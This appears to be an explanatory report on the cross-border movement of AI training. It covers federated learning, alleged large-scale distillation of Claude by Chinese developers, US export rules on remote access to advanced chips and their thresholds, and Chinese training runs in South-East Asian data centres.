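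4. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and applies them to the shared model.
5. The coordinator sends out the new version, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

The network is no obstacle for a detector of this kind. A model with 100 million parameters takes up 400 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, which an ordinary connection can handle. A large language model is much harder to train this way. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 670 gigabytes, which would take about nine minutes to send at ten gigabits per second. The chips in an ordinary data centre combine their results after every batch, often only seconds apart. Sites in different countries would have to train separately for much longer between exchanges, and the longer they did so, the more their copies of the model would differ.

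There are other drawbacks. Every hospital needs chips and people who can run them, and the slowest site delays everyone. If one hospital's scanners produce darker images than another's, their updates may change the model in conflicting ways. The developer also can't look at the scans, so it may never learn that one site labelled a thousand of them wrongly.

Sharing only updates doesn't necessarily keep the data private either, because someone who sees a single hospital's updates can sometimes reconstruct parts of its training examples. The hospitals can use cryptography that reveals only the sum of everyone's updates, or add random noise to hide individual patients, though too much noise makes the model less accurate.

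For this reason, federated learning doesn't automatically satisfy the transfer rules. A European hospital would have to check whether anyone could extract a patient's data from each update, just as regulators check a finished model. Under the American rule, a hospital could probably exchange updates with a Chinese partner if nobody could recover the records from them, but the partner would still end up with a model that had learned from American patients. Federated learning can therefore keep a rival from exploiting people's records without keeping it from training a better model.

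### Distillation across borders

A Chinese developer who wants better training data may find an American model's answers more useful than American medical records. Training on those answers is called distillation. A good answer to a programming problem is the output of an expensive model, and it may include the reasoning that led to it.

Data-transfer laws barely restrict this flow, because a corrected computer program isn't personal data under either the GDPR or the American rule. The main obstacle is the terms on which American companies sell access. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

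#### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

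The alleged volumes then grew quickly. In a letter to American lawmakers, which Lawfare also describes, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The company's September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave a much higher figure for a longer, overlapping period and accused seven Chinese developers in all. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the totals for five of them:

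| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI added its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September.

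An exchange can be one line or many pages. If the average answer ran to 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens, equal to 2 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text. That would be a minor addition to pretraining data but an enormous collection for post-training, and it would fit on a single hard drive.

The US government endorsed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

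One of the advisory's claims can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already published both R1 and V3 by then. The agencies may have meant later versions of the two models.

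#### How much the answers help

Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The gains may be limited to certain skills. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged", meaning that distillation can help a great deal with a skill for which a laboratory has no training process of its own, but much less elsewhere. It also describes most distillation as fairly benign work in which a model cleans and refines data the developer already has.

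That is more believable than the agencies' claim about the "core" of Chinese strategy. The volumes alone are poor evidence for that claim because they measure how much a company collected, not how much worse its model would have been without the material. Outsiders also can't check the attributions, which are based on records that Anthropic holds, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Even so, Anthropic has described its evidence in some detail, and the agencies reached similar conclusions about several American providers.

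In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). If that is true, ByteDance's models roughly indicate what a well-funded Chinese developer can achieve without the outputs of American models.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a company needs advanced chips to extract and use answers on this scale. This argument is only partly convincing, because American data centres do the heavy computation of producing the answers. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on 300 billion tokens of them would take about 2 per cent of the operations used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Chips matter more if the developer uses the American model to grade answers during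 reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, because the developer's own model then has to generate all the answers being graded.

#### Users' data in the exchanges

Distillation can involve personal data, which may travel to the model being distilled rather than from it. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. In some cases, DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work. The conversations included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, many of them customers of services popular in the United States and Europe.

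Anthropic says these practices are probably inconsistent with privacy law but doesn't say which law. If the account is accurate, Chinese companies were sending users' data to an American company. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise unknowingly revealed internal code and working passwords, and a user whom Anthropic links to China's army uploaded surveillance footage from Chengdu. China's export rules might well apply to such material. A European user's messages may have gone to China and then to the United States, and both transfers would raise questions under the GDPR. These rules would still largely not cover the answers that the Chinese companies brought back to China.

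#### Replies and countermeasures

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations as groundless on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote the ministry's position in the state-run *Global Times* that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the reply came before planned talks.

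The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic and the American agencies both call the technique legitimate. They object to distilling a rival's model covertly and against the rival's terms, and the ministry's point about common practice doesn't address that objection.

The US government has so far proposed more rules on distillation than it has adopted. A bipartisan bill in October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and recommended penalizing illicit extraction. It also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains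 Chinese models, so some of this material leaves through ordinary sales. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by mid-October the government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and hadn't used the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, against any of the accused developers for the practice.

The American developers have acted faster. In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes. These early results cover only one company's platform, so they don't show how many distillers gave up and how many switched to another company's model.

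## How does US law restrict renting advanced chips from abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced American chip could usually rent one in another country without a licence. BIS, the agency that runs US export controls, had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network isn't an export. The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that position. It requires a licence to ship chips to a data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A foreign data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers on that scale.

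### Why cloud service wasn't an export

American export controls apply to items, which means goods, software and technical information. A server is a good, so sending one to Shanghai is an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the export regulations don't cover the service of selling customers time on servers that the seller keeps. It reaffirmed that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces this history. BIS took the same view of software that foreigners use on an American server, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

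The distinction mattered little while nearly anyone could buy the best chips. It became a problem in October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China, because a company could still rent chips it was no longer allowed to buy. BIS asked for public comment on cloud services when it tightened the chip controls a year later, but it didn't change its position. The main limit on cloud providers was an older rule that forbids Americans to knowingly support certain weapons and military-intelligence work abroad, whether by shipping goods or providing services.

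In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their servers to train a large model that could help with cyber-attacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had provisionally set the threshold for such models at 10^26 operations, far more than DeepSeek-V3's training used. The proposal would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own chips.

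The proposal relied on emergency powers against foreign hackers, not on export-control law, and Commerce had not issued a final version when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The proposal's customer-identification rules were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2025

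A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen allies and partners would have had nearly free access, and most other countries would have had quotas. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the rule's controls on the weights of closed models and its special authorisations for data-centre operators that meet security requirements.

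The rule would have affected cloud customers mainly through its controls on model weights. A Chinese company could have rented American chips without a licence, but if it used them to train a closed model with more than 10^26 operations, moving the weights to China would have required one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, this left companies unsure about the parts that had only restated earlier BIS guidance, and the uncertainty lasted until the formal repeal in November 2026.

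BIS published new guidance on the day it dropped the rule. An exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS applied similar reasoning to Americans who supported such training. Because a provider seldom knows what its customer's finished model will do, the guidance had little effect on ordinary rentals, and a Shanghai company could still train a commercial chatbot in Malaysia.

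### Selling H200s while worrying about rentals

In January 2026, BIS loosened the controls on physical sales to China. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the company's newer Blackwell chips don't.

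Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American customers' orders, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The total computing power of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers.

The rule also sets conditions on remote access: applicants must list remote users, and the buyer must check its own customers well enough to prevent unauthorised remote use. Otherwise, a Shanghai data centre could buy H200s for a harmless purpose and rent them to a Russian weapons designer. But these conditions applied only to chips that needed a licence under the January rule, so they did not cover a Malaysian data centre that had bought its chips without one.

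*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes cloud access as a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't get chips shipped to them. The institute also expects the H200 policy to help China develop better frontier models by giving it more high-end chips than it would otherwise have.

### The Remote Access Security Act

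Three days before the January rule took effect, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. The current statute covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to that list, so BIS could act even if nothing had been shipped.

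The House vote for the Remote Access Security Act did not itself change the law, because the bill also needs Senate approval and the president's signature. The Senate has a companion bill, S. 3519. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) advised companies to expect more scrutiny of foreign cloud customers, especially those with possible ties to China.

Meanwhile, the administration prepared a rule under its existing powers. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) called it a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that officials might share with industry as early as September.

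### How the November rule works

The rule creates two licence requirements that can apply to the same chip. One depends on who will use the computing power, and the other on the chip's destination country.

Under the first, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will give certain customers access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and roughly twenty others. Under export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a seller deliberately avoids asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to look into customers' direct and indirect ownership.

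The second requirement applies to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Vietnam and most of the Middle East.

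Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sends servers with 2,000 H100 chips to a data centre in Malaysia.

- If the manufacturer knows that a Shanghai company has reserved 1,000 of the chips, it needs a licence on both grounds. A thousand H100s have a TPP of about 15.8 million.
- If all the customers are Malaysian hospitals, the manufacturer still needs a licence because of the destination.
- If an American company owns the data centre, the destination licence falls away, but the Shanghai customer would still trigger the other one.
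- If the hospitals leave a year later and the Shanghai company takes over 1,000 chips, the data centre's operator has to apply for a licence, even if it wasn't a party to the original sale.

The last case depends on how US export law defines "transfer (in-country)". The term includes a change in an item's use within the same foreign country, so a transfer can occur without anyone moving the servers.

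The manufacturer can't escape the rule by building the chips into foreign-made equipment. American controls often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but according to Morrison Foerster, companies can't use this exemption when they know about a prohibited use. The rule also preserves the worldwide reach of the "foreign direct product" rule, which covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's best chips.

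BIS will review applications under the remote-access requirement case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. Its standard is in one respect looser than the one for physical sales, because applications to send Blackwell chips to China still face a presumption of denial, while applications to let a Chinese company rent the same chips in Malaysia don't. The rule's effect will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants.

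#### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that supplied more than the threshold to covered customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't get one must stop providing the service at that scale or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

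The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else, and it comes with reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A company such as ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, but could not also train a chatbot on them.

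That will be hard to check, because recommender systems and language models run on the same chips, and a data centre operator normally sees how much electricity and network capacity a customer uses, not what the customer is calculating. Some recommender systems now use the same kind of neural network as language models, so even inspecting the software may not show which one a customer is running. An operator could ask for audits or restrict which programs may run, but customers have good commercial reasons to refuse.

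#### Why these five countries?

BIS describes the five countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sent there might end up with a forbidden user. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for this. American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company they suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, but the rule doesn't give that case as a reason. A suspected smuggling route through Singapore would also be little evidence of a diversion risk in Brazil.

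The two requirements deal with different problems. A destination licence lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave, which helps against smugglers who lie about where the chips are going. It adds less against an operator that openly rents to a Chinese company, because the first requirement already covers such rentals in every foreign country.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS is also threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats matter because BIS can't easily inspect a data centre in Johor or São Paulo without the host government's help. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures but hasn't specified any.

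### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP measures a chip's theoretical speed. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

With 8-bit numbers the chip does twice as many operations, so the product of operations and bit length is the same. The H200 has more memory but the same arithmetic speed. The H800 that DeepSeek used also has the same arithmetic speed, because Nvidia met the export limits of the time by slowing the links between chips.

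| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100, H200 or H800 | 15,800 | 760 |
| GB200 generation | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 generation | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB200 generation in racks of 72 chips. Each rack has a TPP of 2.88 million, so four racks fit under the threshold but five exceed it. For the GB300 generation, only two racks fit.

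The last two rows differ because BIS uses a chip's highest TPP when the chip can work at several levels of precision. The GB300 is faster than the GB200 mainly at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. At 8 bits, the two chips are about equally fast. A Chinese company that rents GB300s up to the TPP limit therefore gets about a third less 8-bit computing power than one that rents GB200s up to the same limit.

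With 760 H800s, the DeepSeek-V3 training run would take

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 760 chips ≈ 3,670 hours ≈ 153 days.

Taking five months for a training run that took DeepSeek two is slow but feasible. At that pace, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 years. The threshold falls between the scale of a good late-2024 model and the scale at which the largest developers now work.

Few companies would wait five months for a single run, since they couldn't use the cluster for anything else and might find a mistake at the end. The rule should therefore prevent Chinese companies from training large new models on rented chips at one foreign site without a licence. It would apply to a developer that wanted 20,000 chips in Malaysia, and an order of that size is hard to disguise.

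### What remains possible without a licence

The remote-access requirement doesn't cover smaller projects. If a Shanghai company rents 64 chips in Malaysia to train a tumour detector on a German hospital's scans, it uses about a twelfth of the permitted TPP. Much fine-tuning also falls below the limit. With 760 chips, DeepSeek could have finished DeepSeek-V3's later training in under seven hours. Reinforcement learning has since come to need far more computing power, but a company can still adapt an existing model with a modest cluster.

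Companies can also run models without exceeding the threshold. Two of the smallest units that DeepSeek uses to serve DeepSeek-V3 to the public fit under it, and a Chinese company could use them to serve customers in South-East Asia. A popular chatbot might need many more units, but the company could spread them across sites much more easily than a training run, because each user's question needs only one site.

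BIS tried to deal with such spreading by counting linked data centres together. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. An operator with three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese customers therefore has a combined TPP of about 14 million and needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. If the operator cut the links between its three sites, each would be below the threshold.

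The Chinese customers could then no longer use all 900 chips as one cluster. For training, that is largely the result BIS wants, but the customers would lose little if they only wanted to run models.

A customer can also rent from several unrelated operators. Five contracts for 700 chips each would give it 3,500, more than DeepSeek used, without any operator exceeding the limit. An operator may not know about the other contracts. Training one model across all five sites would be slow, but a developer could train a different experimental model at each site, or use some sites to generate answers for reinforcement learning and another to update the model. BIS would have to decide whether connecting the five sites through the customer's own network makes them linked data centres.

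It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each covered customer at a site separately or to all of them together. The rule's preamble refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to supply to "companies". Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed a combined limit, but none would come close to a separate one. The combined limit is stricter and seems to fit the word "aggregate" better, and a cautious operator will probably follow it.

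The limit doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A company that kept 700 H100s busy for three years would never need a licence, even though it would use over 18 million chip-hours, enough for more than six training runs like DeepSeek-V3's. Renting 10,000 chips for a single day would exceed the limit thirteen times over, but would use less than a tenth of the chip-hours of one such run. A limit on total chip-hours would track the amount of training more closely, but it would be harder to apply at the time of shipment, because nobody knows yet how long the customer will rent the chips.

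The largest gap may be for chips in the United States. The rule regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip that stays in Virginia. Under the November rule, a Shanghai company could apparently rent 10,000 chips there from a willing American provider without a licence, provided that no weapons or military-intelligence rule applied. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the Remote Access Security Act as an attempt to cover computing power hosted in the United States. Treating a data centre in Malaysia as the greater danger would be odd, although an American provider is easier to monitor and the US government can order it to close an account.

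### Did BIS have the authority?

BIS has a good case for the part of the rule that covers new shipments. It has long required licences for otherwise unrestricted goods when the exporter knows they will be used in, for example, a missile. A chip being shipped to Malaysia is clearly an item, and BIS can make permission to ship it depend on what the buyer will do with it. On this view, BIS isn't regulating the cloud service. Wiley's lawyers agree that the rule doesn't completely overturn the 2009 position, though they think the rule narrows it substantially.

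Critics can reply that the effect is the same, because the operator loses its licence or its future supply for selling a service that Congress hasn't put under export control. The House passed a bill to give BIS authority over such services, which suggests that many of its members thought BIS lacked it. Latham & Watkins more cautiously calls this a gap that many people perceive. But a bill that hasn't become law is weak evidence of what existing law means, because legislators also vote to confirm powers that an agency already has.

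BIS's legal position is less certain when the chips are already in place. If an operator took on a large Chinese customer after the rule took effect, BIS can argue that the resulting change in the chips' use is a transfer. That is broader than the ordinary meaning of "transfer", but BIS's regulations have defined the word that way for years.

It doesn't work as well for an operator that had the same Chinese customer before November and continues to serve it, because nobody ships anything and neither the user nor the use changes. That may be why BIS threatens these operators with future export restrictions, which it can impose by denying them more chips. This may not worry an operator much if it has all the chips it needs, but most expect to replace their chips within a few years and will need spare parts sooner.

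#### Were earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster says BIS also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that broke the law could face penalties for what it did before November, even if it now gets a licence.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. In the preamble, it describes the existing rules as requiring a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. If "for" means that the company receives the chips, a Malaysian operator that bought its own servers and rented them out did not break those rules. If it also covers buying chips on behalf of a particular tenant, an operator that ordered 5,000 of them to fulfil a contract with a Shanghai company might have needed a licence even before the new control.

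Wiley's account supports the operators. The firm says that before this rule, American export controls didn't stop data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. BIS had published that view twice and never withdrawn it, so it would have difficulty defending penalties against companies that relied on it. The new 90-day period also supports the operators, since BIS would be unlikely to invite them to apply for permission to continue something it considered plainly illegal. Their position would be weaker if they were a front for the tenant, for example if the Shanghai company paid for the chips, chose them and had the right to take them over later.

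Challenging BIS in court would be hard. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the usual grounds for judicial review of regulations, so a challenger would have to argue that BIS acted entirely outside its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. An operator that needs licences from BIS also has reason not to sue. Companies can instead submit comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important topics.

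BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. The rule is probably still valid, since Commerce, BIS's parent department, issued it. But companies with questions about the definition of a linked data centre will have to ask BIS, which didn't write it.

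### How much should count as cloud service?

The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which could describe very different services. At one extreme, a Shanghai company leases whole servers in Malaysia for three years, installs its own software and decides what they compute. It has nearly everything an owner has except the right to remove the machines. At the other, an employee in Shanghai types a question into a chatbot that runs on chips in Malaysia. The employee also uses computing power, but can't choose the model, see its weights or train a new one.

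The case for a broad definition is that customers will otherwise move to whichever service the rule leaves out. If BIS covered only server rental, a Singaporean intermediary could rent servers in its own name and train models for a Chinese customer, who would send data and instructions and receive the finished weights without logging in to a server. The word "indirect" seems intended to cover such arrangements. A broad definition could also cover the use of American models to produce training data. A Chinese developer may value access to those models more than access to the same chips without a model.

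A narrower definition would spare providers from investigating customers who pose little risk. Without one, a company that runs an AI model on 50,000 chips might have to check which of its many thousands of business customers have a Chinese ultimate parent. That check is reasonable for a customer who wants a thousand chips for a year, but not for one who uses the model to translate a few letters. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, an analysis of the 2024 bills by a centre-right Washington think tank, accepted that new restrictions would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military technology, but expected them to hold back AI development in the United States too.

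Restrictions could sensibly depend on how much control the customer has over the chips. A customer who can load their own program or model can train, possibly for purposes the provider can't see, while one who only receives a model's answers can't use the chips to train, and the provider can monitor the questions. This rule would cover the intermediary that trains models to order, because its customer decides what to train and keeps the result. It wouldn't cover distillation, but a limit on TPP is a poor way to control that, since a few hundred chips can produce a very large number of answers.

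The Remote Access Security Act is broader than the November rule because it could apply to any controlled item, including software, and to servers in the United States. It is also less definite, since BIS could set a high threshold or exempt ordinary chatbot use. Congress would give BIS wide power so that the agency could adjust a narrow rule as chips and services change. Cloud providers would then have to plan for changes to the threshold.

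## Where have training, data and staff moved?

Most of the movement has been to South-East Asia, and far more datasets and training runs have moved than engineers. Until November 2026, companies in China could usually rent the newest Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia without a US licence, and some of the country's largest developers trained models there. The remote-access rule has since disrupted the rental business, and Chinese companies are moving some spending back to China, though the evidence covers only a few weeks.

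### Choosing what to move

A developer's data, chips and engineers can be in different places, as long as the data can reach the chips and the engineers are legally allowed to use both. If a rule or a shortage prevents this, the developer can send the data to chips abroad, bring chips to the data, or move engineers to a country where they are allowed to work with both. Each option costs money, takes time and carries legal risk.

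For a Chinese developer of a general language model, moving the data abroad is usually easiest. Most of the text is public, so China's export review seldom applies, and the finished model is small enough to send back over a network. Bringing chips into China is harder. The United States requires a licence, and China banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*.

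By contrast, a Shanghai hospital training a tumour detector on 40,000 patients' scans would probably do better to use whatever chips it can get in China. It would need the Chinese internet regulator's approval to export the scans, and the detector needs few chips.

Delay can matter more than price. Suppose a developer spends eight weeks preparing data to take abroad, then eight weeks training a model there on rented Nvidia chips. Chips half as fast at home would finish in the same sixteen weeks if training could start immediately. Going abroad saves time only if the chips at home are slower than that or too few, or if the developer can use the prepared data for several models.

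A government or supplier can also end a foreign chip rental partway through a training run, a risk that developers don't face with chips they own at home.

### Training in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia

The most detailed account of such a move is the *Wall Street Journal* article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). It describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips, about a third more than the training text of DeepSeek-V3. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, which it had also used in July 2024.

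Before the trip, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks optimising the datasets and adjusting the training program, knowing that major changes would be difficult once the data had left. The travellers returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

The company flew the drives because it thought an internet transfer could take months. Sending 80 terabytes would take about 18 hours at ten gigabits per second and 74 days at 100 megabits per second, so the company was presumably planning around a connection closer to the slower speed. The size of a dataset is therefore a weaker barrier than the speed of the link across the border, and flying the drives avoids both.

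Renting the servers was probably legal under American law at the time, since BIS didn't treat cloud service as an export. Huang and Lin are more cautious, pointing out that several intermediaries usually stand between the Chinese user and the American chip company, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has broken a rule. China's data-export law applies to data carried on a hard drive in a suitcase as well as data sent over a network, so the company's legal position in China depended on what the images and videos showed. Malaysia's government looked into the story, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

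#### The larger companies

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres across South-East Asia. This had become more common since April, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The companies mostly leased capacity from non-Chinese operators. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, using Nvidia chips it had stockpiled.

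The newspaper also found that China's data law kept some of the work in China. A developer could train a general model in Malaysia, but could adapt it to a Chinese customer's private data only in China. Under the two countries' rules, developers therefore pretrained models where the chips were and customised them where the data was held.

The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* described a deal for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought the servers for about $100 million. In March 2026 the newspaper reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a cloud company from the region.

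These figures allow a rough comparison with the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. The estimates assume eight H100-class chips per server in the first two cases and 40,000 TPP per Blackwell chip.

| Chinese user | Place | Reported chips | Multiple of the November 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that flew in its data | Malaysia | 300 servers | About 3 |
| Beijing technology firm | Malaysia | 200 servers | About 2 |
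| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 chips | About 8 |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 chips | About 120 |

According to Huang and Lin, the Beijing firm in the second row took over a lease that the data centre had intended for an American cloud company. If any of these users has all its chips at one site, the data centre there would now need a licence. Even the smallest user had about twice the permitted computing power, so the rule affects start-ups as well as companies of ByteDance's size.

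#### How much of the region's capacity serves China?

*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, or about a third. Those 29 could hold much more or much less than a third of the computing power. The analysis counts a data centre among them whether Chinese companies rent all of it or one room, and it doesn't separate training from running models.

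Malaysia has grown fastest. It imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, though some of those chips were for Western customers. Emont, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route*, visited a construction site the size of 117 football fields at Senawang, an hour from Kuala Lumpur, where a Chinese company planned to use advanced Nvidia chips. Industry leaders told them that Chinese demand could make Malaysia the world's second-largest data-centre hub, after Virginia. Builders were still moving earth at the site the week before the US announced its rule, so the Chinese company now needs a licence it didn't need when it planned the project.

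### Chinese capacity inside the United States

A Chinese company can also build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. This is legal, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. The November rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

Chinese companies have used data centres in the United States for years. Alibaba's cloud business runs data centres in Silicon Valley and Virginia, and in 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. These examples don't show how many AI chips Chinese companies now control in the country, or how many they use for training.

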